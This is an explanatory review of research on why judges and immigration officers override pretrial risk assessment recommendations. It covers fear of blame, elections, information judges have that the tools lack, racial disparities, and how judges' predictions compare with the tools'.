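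These conclusions assume that, before any recommendation, the judge weighs the two errors exactly as the designer does, but a judge who already fears blame weighs them differently. If the designer wants money bail only above a 10% risk and fear has lowered the judge's threshold to 5%, a lenient recommendation that moves her back to 10% corrects the decision. Albright similarly suggests that recommendations can bring judges' incentives closer to the policymaker's aims.

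### When immigration officers lost the option to release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to help decide whether to detain people during immigration proceedings. Until June 5, 2017, the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed release from the possible recommendations. Officers could still release people, and an ICE spokesman quoted in the American Bar Association's ABA Journal said that deportation officers always made the final decision.

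In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions just before and just after the change. Releases, including those on bond, fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers became only slightly more willing to override a recommendation to detain, although the tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

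This supports Albright's finding that recommendations influence decisions, but it is a less precise test. At the same time, ICE cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds and changed the flight risk scores. Hausman says he can't measure how much of the fall came from the new scores and how much from the new recommendations.

Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release, but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no criminal court where judges are so unwilling to reject a recommendation to detain. A strong general preference for detention would also produce this pattern of overrides, so it doesn't prove that recommendations to detain had more influence than recommendations to release.

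The officers are not elected, so fear of losing an election can't explain their behaviour. They answer to supervisors, and Hausman suggests that this lack of independence may be why they followed the tool so closely. After the change, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who released someone against the tool's recommendation. This gave officers a reason to agree with the tool even if the person they wanted to release would never have committed a crime.

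## Tests of whether fear of blame drives overrides

If judges override lenient recommendations because they fear blame, they should become stricter when crimes by released defendants get attention or when an election is near. Judges with secure jobs should react less. The public should also blame a judge less for a bad release if the judge followed the tool, or judges should at least believe that it would. Researchers have tested parts of each prediction, but much of their evidence is about harshness in general rather than overrides.

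A judge can become harsher without reacting to the tool. Suppose she normally releases 88 of every 100 defendants the tool recommends releasing and 67 of every 100 it recommends detaining. Before an election, she becomes stricter with everyone and releases five fewer in each group. Her harsher overrides rise from 12 to 17 and her lenient overrides fall from 67 to 62, so the total stays at 79. To show that blame changes how judges treat a recommendation, researchers need to find a reaction that depends on what the tool recommended.

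### After a violent arrest

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city whose tool recommends either release or detention. They examined each judge's decisions after the judge heard the case of a defendant arrested, while on release, for homicide or another violent first-degree felony. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and the defendants in later hearings had no connection to the crime, so the case gave the judge almost no information about how risky they were.

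The comparison covers 60 judges, nine of whom never heard such a case. For the other 51, the economists tracked release decisions over the four shifts before each judge's first such case and the four shifts after it. The table shows the average change over the four later shifts. The true change probably lies within two standard errors of each estimate.

| Group | Change in release rate (percentage points) | Standard error |
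|---|---|---|
| All cases | −5.4 | 1.7 |
| Judges who probably predict worse than the tool | −5.6 | 2.2 |
| The remaining judges | +0.2 | 2.2 |
| Non-white defendants | −10.0 | 2.3 |
| White defendants | −0.7 | 2.4 |
| Defendants on probation or parole | −9.4 | 3.8 |
| Defendants not on probation or parole | −3.6 | 1.2 |

The gap between white and non-white defendants is too large to put down to chance. The other two splits are less certain.

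The effect was brief. Releases fell most in the second shift after the case and were back to their usual level by the fourth.

The fall was concentrated among defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, so it is evidence about overrides as well as harshness. The chance of a harsher override rose by 5.2 percentage points. Judges in this city normally reject about 12% of recommendations to release, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from NBER, which published the paper. An override here means that the defendant stayed in jail. If a judge demanded $500 and the defendant paid it, the case counts as a release, so the figures miss the small bail amounts that judges may set to protect themselves.

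Angelova and colleagues suggest that the reaction comes from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They don't attribute it to fear of blame. A judge who has just heard about a killing by a released defendant may overestimate the danger posed by the next defendant, even if nobody would ever blame her for the outcome. Angelova and colleagues also found that misconduct among released defendants fell by only 0.1 points, although with a standard error of 2.5 they can't rule out a real improvement.

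Fear of blame could produce the same pattern, because the case may remind a judge of what would have happened to her if she had signed the release. But the judges were responding to cases in their own courtrooms, not to news stories. A better test would compare overrides after violent arrests that reached the front page with overrides after equally violent arrests that didn't.

The reaction's short duration fits a vivid memory better than a worry about keeping one's job, because a judge's next election is no further away after four shifts. This isn't decisive, since fear can fade while the danger stays the same. Still, such short reactions could explain years of frequent overrides in Kentucky only if every judge constantly saw cases this serious.

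The result also fits poorly with the idea that a recommendation to release gives judges cover from blame, since judges became stricter with the defendants who had one. Albright found that such recommendations made Kentucky judges more lenient in borderline cases, so any cover they give may be too weak to reassure a judge who has just heard about a murder.

### Before an election

The same three economists studied elections in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, using 38,953 bail hearings from November 2016 to July 2019. Seventeen of the 55 judges were up for reelection in 2017. The economists compared quarterly changes in their decisions with those of the other 38 judges, from a year before the general election to a year after. The tool recommended detention for 20% of the defendants seen by each group of judges.

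| Over the whole period | Judges up for reelection | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 9,513 | 29,440 |
| Released, all defendants | 84% | 83% |
| Released when the tool recommended release | 89% | 88% |
| Released when the tool recommended detention | 68% | 67% |

Just before the vote, judges up for reelection became much more likely to detain high-risk defendants when the tool recommended it. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, so the averages are almost identical. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

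The election led these judges to make fewer lenient overrides, so they followed the tool's recommendations more closely. This fits fear of blame well, because an opponent can do more damage with a release that went against the tool's recommendation than with one that followed it. A nervous judge would therefore cut back on lenient overrides first.

But a judge who became stricter with risky defendants without looking at the recommendation would also seem to follow it more often. Judges were releasing two-thirds of this group, so a stricter judge could have detained many more of them. Comparing defendants just above and just below the tool's cut-off would help separate the two explanations. If the gap in their release rates widened before the election, the recommendation itself probably had more influence on judges than before.

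The sample is also small, with 17 judges and one election, so a few unusual judges could strongly influence the result. The other 38 judges weren't necessarily secure, as some may have faced voters in later years.

Elections also did not make harsher overrides more common than lenient ones. The judges made about 10 harsher overrides and 13 lenient ones per 100 hearings, whereas in Kentucky harsher overrides were more common. The tool recommended detention for 20% of defendants and judges detained only about 16%, so lenient overrides had to outnumber harsher ones.

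Earlier research on elections was mostly about sentencing. Huber and Gordon (2004) examined 22,095 Pennsylvania cases from the 1990s and found that judges became more punitive as their reelection approached. Their theory resembles the blame account because it assumes that voters notice overly light sentences more readily than overly heavy ones. Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013) found that Washington State judges' sentences for serious crimes were around 10% longer at the end of the judges' electoral cycle than at the beginning.

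The Washington judges also departed above the sentencing guidelines about 50% more often by the end of the election cycle. These departures resemble overriding a risk tool to be harsher, so the study is more relevant here than one that measured only sentence length. But the guidelines are based on the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record, and they don't predict what he will do. A judge who wants to look tough on crime has a reason to exceed them even if she isn't worried that a particular person will reoffend.

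Part of a judge's election result is outside her control. In *Goodbye, Montesquieu*, Fontana, Nannicini and Snyder (2026) studied close races for governor from 1946 to 2023 and found that when a party won the governorship, its judicial candidates gained votes in later partisan elections. A narrow result in a governor's race can therefore make a judge's seat more or less safe.

Researchers could test the blame account by comparing judges from the two parties after a very close race for governor. If concern for job security drives harsher overrides, judges from the winning party should make fewer of them than judges from the losing party. The comparison would need to account for any general difference in strictness between the parties, for example by using states where each party had won narrowly at different times.

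### Elected and appointed judges

According to the University of Chicago Center for Effective Government, 87% of roughly 10,000 state trial and appellate judges will face voters at some point. Some run against an opponent, while others face a retention election, in which voters only choose whether to keep the judge. In a retention election, there is no rival with a reason to pay for advertisements about a bad release.

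Researchers usually compare Kentucky, where judges are elected and the release rate rose only four percentage points after HB 463, with New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and the jail population fell sharply. Stevenson and Doleac mention how judges are selected as one possible reason for the difference. If fear of voters causes judges to make harsher overrides, New Jersey's judges should make fewer of these overrides.

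Comparing two states can't show whether the way a state chooses its judges affects how often they override recommendations. Even if it had no effect, the state with appointed judges would look more compliant about half the time by chance. The smaller jail population in New Jersey, where judges are appointed, also reflects a much broader reform and doesn't measure how often judges rejected recommendations.

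Appointed judges still face political pressure, and in New Jersey that pressure may have favoured release. Two successive governors championed the reform, so a judge who hoped for reappointment had some reason to make it work. If that explains New Jersey's result, judges there were responding to whoever controlled their jobs, and the result isn't evidence of how they would behave if nobody did.

Frequent harsher overrides don't require an election, which is a problem for the simple version of the argument. Virginia's judges are reappointed by the legislature rather than by voters, yet they rejected 58% of the recommendations to divert low-risk offenders. Immigration officers, who don't face voters either, rejected well over half of their tool's recommendations to release. However, both groups are accountable to someone, and neither was deciding bail in a criminal court.

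A comparison within one state would be stronger, because the law and the courts would be the same. New York's intermediate appeals courts offer a model. Their justices must win contested partisan elections to be eligible for appointment by the governor, and they need the support of both the voters and the governor to keep their seats. *Racial Bias in Criminal Appeals* (2021) compares pressure from voters with pressure from the governor within the same set of cases, drawn from about 38,000 opinions issued between 2003 and 2017. These appeals involve no risk score and no immediate decision about release, so a similar study of bail would need a state that uses both election and appointment for its lower courts.

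Judges in the same city can also differ for reasons unrelated to their job security. Inquest, a magazine about criminal justice, reports that New York City judges who used to be prosecutors or police officers are more likely than other judges to detain people charged with violent felonies. They also set higher bail. The differences in detention and in how often judges set bail largely disappear for most lower-level charges, where a 2020 law made release mandatory in nearly all cases.

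The article suggests that judges are harsher in violent cases partly because they fear for their reputations, but it doesn't test this. The same newspapers cover all of these judges, so a difference between former prosecutors and their colleagues is more likely to come from their outlook than from how much blame they face, unless former prosecutors worry about blame more. The comparison also doesn't involve recommendations from a risk assessment tool, so it is evidence about harshness but not about overrides.

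### What judges said in interviews

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges from four large urban courts about how they used scores. The judges made up 44% of those assigned to pretrial hearings in these courts, which the article calls Northwest, Midwest, South and West counties. The interviews took place between July 2022 and July 2023 and averaged 52 minutes. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in Midwest County.

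Several judges described the fear that the blame account assumes. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Jones, said a judge's "worst nightmare" was to let someone out on a lower bond who then hurt somebody. When such stories appeared on the news, Jones thought "that could have been any of us". Judges in South County had a rule named after the local newspaper. Judge Ryan explained that they didn't want a ruling to put them in the next day's paper.

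Esthappan found no similar public process for holding judges to account when they restricted low-risk defendants. Esthappan concludes that judges take a political risk when they release someone against a score, but not when they are harsher than the score, and argues that they therefore used scores selectively. Judges began most of the hearings that Esthappan watched by saying that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was politically unhelpful, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief moral assessment of the case.

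In one hearing, Judge Garcia overrode a low risk score and ordered the defendant detained. The defendant faced felony battery charges involving a gun with an extended magazine, which holds more ammunition than usual. Garcia interrupted the public defender, who was arguing for release based on the score, and said that the nature of the charge outweighed the low score.

Fear of the newspapers could explain that decision, but Garcia had given another reason months earlier. She had told Esthappan that the tool did not account for such weapons, which she called "straight up killing machines". She also said she rejected high scores that she thought too severe, and gave the example of a 62-year-old with a long record and a tenth of a gram of crack. Someone who overrides the tool in both directions and can explain why may simply disagree with it.

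The clearest description of cover involves leniency. Judge Hall said that judges sometimes use the score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". If a victim wants the defendant locked up, Hall can say that the statute and the score require a bond that protects others in the community. Albright had this kind of cover in mind for Kentucky. It is slightly at odds with Esthappan's broader conclusion that judges used scores to justify punitive conditions, though judges seem to have used them to justify both leniency and punitive conditions.

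Blame doesn't always push judges towards detention. Judge Anderson complained that people who dislike a decision can shout at a judge on her front lawn or call her a racist on social media, and that ethics rules stop her from replying. An accusation of racism is at least as likely to follow a harsh decision as a lenient one. Judge Thomas claimed not to care what the public thought of his decisions, but he did care whether people thought he was paying attention.

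Elections alone don't explain the differences between courts. Esthappan names South and West as the counties where judges stood for reelection. But judges in Northwest and Midwest, where bail reform had become a public controversy, seemed more concerned about the political standing of risk scores. Such controversy may worry judges as much as an election does.

Interviews can show that judges know about the danger of blame and discuss it with each other, but not how many decisions it changes. Esthappan says the study does not systematically measure effects on release. Judges may also misjudge their own habits. In a 2019 national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with the tool's recommendations, while the median Kentucky judge in Stevenson and Doleac's data rejected about two-thirds of recommendations. The survey covered other places and a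 different period, but the contrast is large enough to cast doubt on self-reports.

### Whether the public blames a judge less for following a tool

Judge Hall expects a score to make an unpopular decision easier to defend. In 2021 and 2022, researchers used three samples of Americans to test whether the public would blame a judge less when a score supported his decision. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In one version, the judge had decided alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended probation and the judge had agreed, or they had recommended jail and the judge had refused. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

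In the first two samples, about 2,800 people, the judge who agreed with the algorithm received slightly more blame than a judge who had decided alone, by 9% of the scale, or less than one point. If following a tool protected judges from blame, he should have received the least. A judge who had rejected the algorithm's advice to jail the man received 6% more blame than the judge who had decided alone. The difference in blame between following and rejecting the advice could have been due to chance, and so could the differences between an algorithm's advice and a probation officer's. The researchers also found no effect on whether participants would vote for the judge.

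A third sample, of 1,423 people, showed differences in the same direction, but they were too small to distinguish from zero. The safest reading is that the algorithm had little effect on blame, not that following it increases blame.

Some participants thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up his duty to use his own judgement, and they blamed him more for it. This belief accounted for about two-thirds of the small increase in blame for following the algorithm, though the researchers warn that this part of the analysis is fragile. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, the participants who trusted experts most blamed him about 33% more than those who trusted them least. A judge might therefore have more reason to follow a tool in a county where people trust experts.

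These results are evidence against the idea that following a recommendation protects judges from blame, but weaker evidence against the idea that judges believe it does. A judge acts on the blame she expects, and she may expect protection that she wouldn't get. The participants also read a short, neutral account of a sentencing decision, whereas a voter is more likely to hear about a bail decision from an opponent's advertisement, which might mention a recommendation that the judge ignored but leave out one that she followed.

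The experiment also can't show whether people blame judges more for being too lenient than for detaining someone needlessly. In every version, the judge was too lenient and somebody died. The researchers couldn't write a matching case of needless detention, because nobody can know what a jailed person would have done. A future experiment could partly test this by telling participants that a man lost his job and home during two months in jail on a charge that prosecutors later dropped. It would vary whether a tool had recommended his release.

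People seem fairly tolerant of pretrial risk when no harm has happened yet. Scurich and Krauss asked 420 Californians how much risk of a missed court date or new crime they would accept, according to Palo Alto University's *Bail reform*, a summary of their 2020 article. The typical respondent accepted release at a risk of up to 33% and thought detention was justified at 60% or more, though answers varied widely. In Kentucky in 2018, about 21% of released defendants missed court and 11% faced a new charge. Even if no defendant did both, the total would be about 32%, just under the 33% that the typical respondent accepted.

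That survey measured attitudes to risk in the abstract, without stories about victims, so it doesn't show how the same people would treat a judge after a released defendant killed someone. But if its results are roughly right, judges who require money bail from low-risk defendants are stricter than voters want them to be before anything goes wrong, perhaps because they expect voters to apply a different standard afterwards.

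Scores may also make people more cautious when they have no career to protect. In one experiment, 2,140 members of the public made simulated government decisions, including pretrial ones. Seeing a risk assessment made them give more weight to increases in perceived risk, even though they faced no election or press coverage. A judge who reacts strongly to a worrying score may be doing the same thing, so fear of blame isn't necessarily the cause even when judges become harsher only after their court adopts a tool.

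## Other reasons for overrides, and whether they improve decisions

A judge who doesn't fear blame might still require $500 bail from a defendant whom the tool rates as low risk, because she thinks the tool is wrong about him or because she hasn't looked at it. Researchers know less about such reasons than about how often judges override. *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making*, which surveyed 146 US professionals, notes that few studies have examined why judges don't follow pretrial tools.

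A judge's reason for overriding the tool affects whether the override improves the decision. Overriding should lead to better decisions when the judge has information the tool lacks, but it probably won't when the judge acts out of fear, habit or misplaced confidence.

### Trust in their own judgement

For *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three cities that had adopted the PSA early. All the judges saw some value in it, but those who liked it most tended to recommend it for younger and less experienced colleagues, while in their own cases they treated it as confirmation of what they had already decided. One called it "fantastic" for judges who "don't feel confident to go deeper".

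Another judge guessed that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool about 60%, and the two together about 80%. Nobody had measured this, but it explains how a judge can respect a tool and still override it. A judge who believes her own knowledge adds 20 percentage points would expect to make worse decisions if she followed the tool every time.

Judges' record at prediction doesn't justify much confidence. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) describes a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, estimated how likely 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between the judges' predictions and what the defendants had done was about 0.2 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Predicting behavior over two decades is harder than predicting it over the few months before a trial, so judges may do better when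 deciding bail.

Presenting the scores more clearly may not change judges' decisions. In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023) gave invented cases to 246 people who work in pretrial courts. Some read the chance of success and others the chance of failure, given as either a probability or a frequency. Neither difference affected how often they recommended release with or without conditions.

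A judge who overrides because she trusts her own predictions should override toward both release and detention, and no more often before an election. She should also respond to evidence that she was wrong. A court could tell her how defendants with the same scores behaved when her colleagues released them. Good results should persuade her to release more people if she mainly cares about accuracy, but should have less effect if she fears blame, because she could still lose her job over a single terrible case.

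### Facts that the tool lacks

Judges often have information that risk assessment tools leave out. Several judges interviewed by DeMichele and colleagues said that in domestic violence cases they wanted to see police reports, the victim's statement and any history of abuse. Another said he would override the tool if he knew a defendant had mental health problems or faced a weapons charge.

Such facts can also favour release. One judge said people who are repeatedly charged with public nuisance offences score as very high risk, and she was inclined to override the recommendation against releasing them. Shameka Parrish-Wright, who managed the Kentucky site of the Bail Project, told The Intercept that her homeless clients return to court when the organisation helps them. A judge who knows about that help has a good reason to be more lenient than the score alone would justify.

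But judges may get the extra information mostly from one side. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers recommended overriding the tool in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Judges there generally decided from the officer's report before speaking to the defendant or either lawyer. Kentucky judges heard a police account over the phone, with no defence lawyer on the call. A judge who used such information honestly would make more harsh overrides than lenient ones, even if nobody blamed her for a release.

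Researchers could test whether one-sided information leads judges to make harsher overrides by having defence lawyers speak at first hearings on randomly chosen days. If it does, harsher overrides should be less common on those days. Judges would face much the same blame for a release that goes wrong whether or not a defence lawyer spoke, so fear of blame probably would not explain the difference.

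### Tools that judges ignore

In 2020, Pennsylvania told its criminal courts to consult a new sentencing tool, the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Some didn't know it existed, and one asked how the recommendation was supposed to arrive.

The state had weakened the tool after years of public criticism. It no longer showed judges a risk score. For low- and high-risk defendants, it instead encouraged judges to order more information, usually a report by a probation officer. In Philadelphia and many other counties, these reports mostly contained things a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. Other counties' reports already included a different risk assessment, so judges there saw no need for another.

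Some judges resented the idea of a formula. "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot", one said. Most also worried about racial bias and about treating defendants as less than human. Pruss considers these reasons secondary, because even judges who called themselves "cheerleaders" for risk assessment dismissed this tool, and most of the judges interviewed wanted more data when sentencing.

In Pennsylvania, ignoring the tool could be the lenient choice because a report can take 60 days. One judge refused to let a defendant "sit eight more weeks in jail because some computer program said so". This is very different from a bail judge rejecting a recommendation to release.

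Some judges in the mid-Atlantic city and Kentucky may have ignored their risk assessment tools, but that probably doesn't explain most overrides there. If judges ignore a tool, defendants just above and just below its cut-off should get the same decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Kentucky's judges also responded when HB 463 added a recommendation.

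### Too few alternatives to jail

Virginia's judges could divert people only to existing programmes, and bail judges may face the same limit. Garrett and Monahan call this the treatment-resource hypothesis in the published version of their Virginia study. It is more plausible for sentencing than for bail, because a judge needs no programme to release someone on a promise to return to court. A shortage of treatment places can hardly explain why Kentucky's judges so often refused non-financial release to low risk defendants. It could explain more of the refusals for moderate risk defendants, whom a judge might release if the county offered drug testing or supervision.

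If judges override the tool partly because treatment places are short, overrides should fall after a county opens a new treatment programme. Fear of blame could produce the same result, since a judge who orders supervision can say later that she took precautions. Looking at who judges send to the programme would better distinguish the two explanations. Judges who had lacked treatment places should mainly send people with drug problems, while judges who wanted protection from criticism should also send defendants who don't need treatment but whose release might look bad.

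### Race and the meaning of "moderate risk"

Albright (2019) studied how Kentucky judges responded to risk scores in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. In later slides on the same courts, Albright reported that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Stevenson told The Intercept that "for white defendants, moderate risk was interpreted as low risk", while judges took the same label as a warning about Black defendants.

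A recommendation meant to treat people with equal scores equally can therefore widen the gap in how judges treat them. Pruss reports that this happened in Kentucky, and that Virginia judges who used a risk tool sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

A statewide racial gap in override rates doesn't prove that individual judges treat defendants differently by race. Suppose judges in one county override 60% of lenient recommendations regardless of race, and judges in another override 20%. If two-thirds of Black defendants are in the first county and two-thirds of white defendants are in the second, the overall override rates will be about 47% for Black defendants and 33% for white defendants. Kentucky's counties differ enough for this to matter, so the best comparison is between defendants with the same score before the same judge.

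The experiment by Zottola and colleagues avoids this problem because it used invented cases and varied only the details. When the defendant was white, participants were more likely to add conditions to release if the defendant was high risk than if he was low risk. When the defendant was Black, the risk level made no clear difference, so a low score helped Black defendants less than white defendants.

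Another approach is to compare rearrest rates among the riskiest defendants judges are willing to release. If judges hold Black and white defendants to the same standard, these rates should be similar for both groups. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), who found lower rates among the Black defendants, so judges had required them to be safer to release them. That research covers release decisions in general, not overrides.

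Fear of blame could also produce racial differences in overrides. A judge may expect more public anger if a Black defendant commits a crime, as the Willie Horton advertisement suggests. If so, the racial gap in overrides should widen as an election approaches. If the gap comes from judges' beliefs about who is dangerous, it should be about the same whether or not an election is near, and it should also appear among people who can't be blamed for the outcome. Participants in the experiment judged invented defendants, so nobody could blame them for a bad outcome. Their results therefore somewhat favour the explanation based on beliefs, though people may bring habits from court to a survey.

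### What judges report about themselves

In a national survey, 79% of judges said they always or often follow the tool, which makes overrides look much rarer than they do in Kentucky's records. *What Do Criminal Justice Professionals Think About Risk Assessment at Pretrial?* found that views of the tools among judges, lawyers and pretrial staff in 30 jurisdictions were consistent in some respects and varied in others.

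The survey answers could still be true. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city agreed with their tool in 82% of cases, so most of them could truthfully say that they often decided in line with it. But they would often have agreed by chance, because the tool recommended release for 84% of defendants and judges released 83%. A judge who released 83% of defendants at random, without seeing the recommendation, would still agree with it about 72% of the time.

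Judges may also exaggerate how closely they follow a tool, because following it sounds responsible and gives them an excuse if a release goes wrong. Researchers could check this by comparing what each judge says with what she decides in cases where the tool's recommendation differs from her usual practice. Agreement in other cases shows very little, since she would probably have made the same decision without the tool.

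### Why it is hard to tell whether overrides help

Suppose 1,000 defendants come before a judge, and 10% of them would commit misconduct if released. She decides to jail 300. The table shows how much her choice of those 300 matters.

| Whom the judge jails | Misconduct prevented | People jailed needlessly | Misconduct rate among the 700 released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 people at random | 30 | 270 | 10% |
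| 300 people with a 20% risk | 60 | 240 | 5.7% |
| 300 people with a 5% risk, by mistake | 15 | 285 | 12.1% |

A judge who can pick out people with twice the average risk prevents twice as much misconduct as one who chooses at random, and needlessly jails 30 fewer people. Even so, four out of five of the people she jails would have committed no misconduct. If she overrides the tool to jail people from the 5% group instead of some from the 20% group, she jails more people needlessly and prevents less misconduct.

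A court can't fill in the two middle columns from its own records, because it sees what happens only to the people it releases. It can calculate the last column, but a rate of 5.7% might mean the judge chose well or her defendants were unusually safe.

Lenient overrides are easier to examine because the defendants are released and their behaviour can be observed. In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants whom judges released against a recommendation to detain were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those released as recommended. The overrides weren't necessarily mistakes, since the judges may have released the safest people in a risky group. Confirming that would require knowing how the defendants they jailed would have behaved if released.

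### A simulation without the judge

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tried to estimate what would happen if an algorithm made the release decisions. They trained a machine-learning model on New York City defendants whom judges had released. They mostly analyzed missed court dates, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

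To deal with the missing outcomes, the researchers took advantage of some judges being much more lenient than others. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, then simulated jailing those the model rated riskiest until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge. Because all of these defendants had in fact been released, the researchers knew how each had behaved and could compare the model's choices with the stricter judge's.

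In the wider simulation, the model could either reduce misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing misconduct. The judges had been releasing many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones.

Two of the researchers, Ludwig and Mullainathan, later described limits of such work. Judges usually have more information than the algorithm, and they may have goals that the recorded outcomes don't measure. Some tools that courts adopted were no more accurate than the judges. In practice a judge also makes the final decision, so a simulation that leaves the judge out can't show what effect a tool will have in court. In the Dane County trial, giving judges a score hardly changed their decisions overall.

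### Comparing judges with the tool they override

Angelova and colleagues studied what judges add when they can override a risk assessment tool in actual use. Their data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. As before, defendants who paid bail count as released.

| The tool recommended | Share of cases | Judge overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 84% | 12% |
| Detention | 16% | 54% |
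| Either | 100% | 18% |

Out of every 100 cases, judges made about ten harsher overrides and nine lenient ones. (The economists' election study used a different set of hearings, so its figures differ.)

The court ran day and night, and judges worked rotating shifts. Defendants arrested at about the same time were assigned to judges largely by chance, so the judges saw similar mixes of people. The economists used this to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

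A strict judge jails some of the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, so the misconduct rate among those she releases may differ from what it would be if the whole group were released. The two rates should be close for a very lenient judge, who releases nearly all of them. The economists plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, fitted a straight line and read off its value at 100% release. They estimated a misconduct rate of 13.8% for defendants recommended for release and 14.7% for all defendants.

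They repeated the calculation at other cut-offs to estimate the misconduct rate if the court released only the 70%, 80% or 90% of defendants the tool rated safest. They then compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. For example, they compared the results of a judge who released 80% of her defendants with the estimate for releasing the tool's safest 80%.

If the economists had assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool.

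Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the judges had released the same number of people in the tool's order, or about 300 extra offences a year in the city. The version of the study published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main result.

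They also found that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. That finding is less certain, because its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40%. It also depends heavily on the estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. Per 1,000 defendants, that makes 132 cases, compared with 147 if judges had released everyone. The 170 people jailed would therefore have added only 15 cases, a rate of about 9%, which would mean that judges were jailing safer people than the ones they released.

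But the estimate of 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were 16.7%, the jailed defendants would have added 35 cases, a rate of about 21%, and judges would have been jailing riskier people. The finding that judges did worse than the tool is firmer. It held when the economists changed how they drew the line, and when they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the full range of possible outcomes beyond that. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

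The economists also built a machine-learning model like the one in the New York simulation, using the same information as the city's points-based tool. It would have lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 points on average, and 95% of judges did worse than the model.

### Caution or poor prediction?

These results help separate fear of blame from other causes of overrides, because fear that makes a judge stricter with everyone can't explain why 90% of judges did worse than the tool. Suppose a judge ranks defendants by risk in the same order as the tool, but fear makes her jail 30% of them instead of 16%. She will override many recommendations to release, but since she jails the riskiest defendants first, as the tool would, her misconduct rate will match the tool's at a 70% release rate.

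Fear could still make a judge's predictions look poor if she focused on preventing violent crimes that would embarrass her and overlooked likely missed court dates. The economists checked this by counting only new violent crimes, and then by weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. On the second measure, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. So the judges weren't giving up accuracy on minor misconduct to get better results on serious crime.

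The judges who predicted worse than the tool were more likely than the others to release people charged with violence against an adult. They were also more likely to release people whom a pretrial officer had flagged as a danger or for another aggravating reason. A judge who feared blame would probably do the opposite. She might jail people whose release would look bad in hindsight, even if they were unlikely to offend, and give an alarming charge more weight than a long record of missed court dates.

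Fear may still explain part of how many people judges jail. It is a poor explanation of why they choose the wrong ones.

### What set the better judges apart

About 10% of judges did better than the tool. To study them, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. They put a judge in the weaker group if there was at least a 90% chance that she did worse than the tool, and put everyone else in the better group, which therefore probably included some judges who also did worse. On average, the better group reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points compared with the tool, while the weaker group increased it by 3.5 points.

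Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so their results weren't just luck. The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, so they didn't do better simply by following it more. The two groups had similar experience and political affiliations, and having been a prosecutor made no clear difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, though that figure is rough because there were only 62 judges.

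The groups also used the tool's information in much the same way. The economists modeled each group's decisions using only the factors the tool considers. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the other things they noticed seem to have helped. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which means they would have made better decisions by following their usual pattern and ignoring everything else.

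Some of those distractions appear in the reports judges read. The weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or who lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also the ones who became stricter after hearing that another judge's defendant had been arrested for a violent crime.

The economists also surveyed 28 of the judges about what they consider when deciding whether to require money bail. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and what the defendant could afford, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographics, especially race. In the court records, the judges who predicted better also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of all judges had a smaller gap than the tool would have produced.

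For defendants with the same score, the weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely than the better judges to set money bail. The better judges were about 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions.

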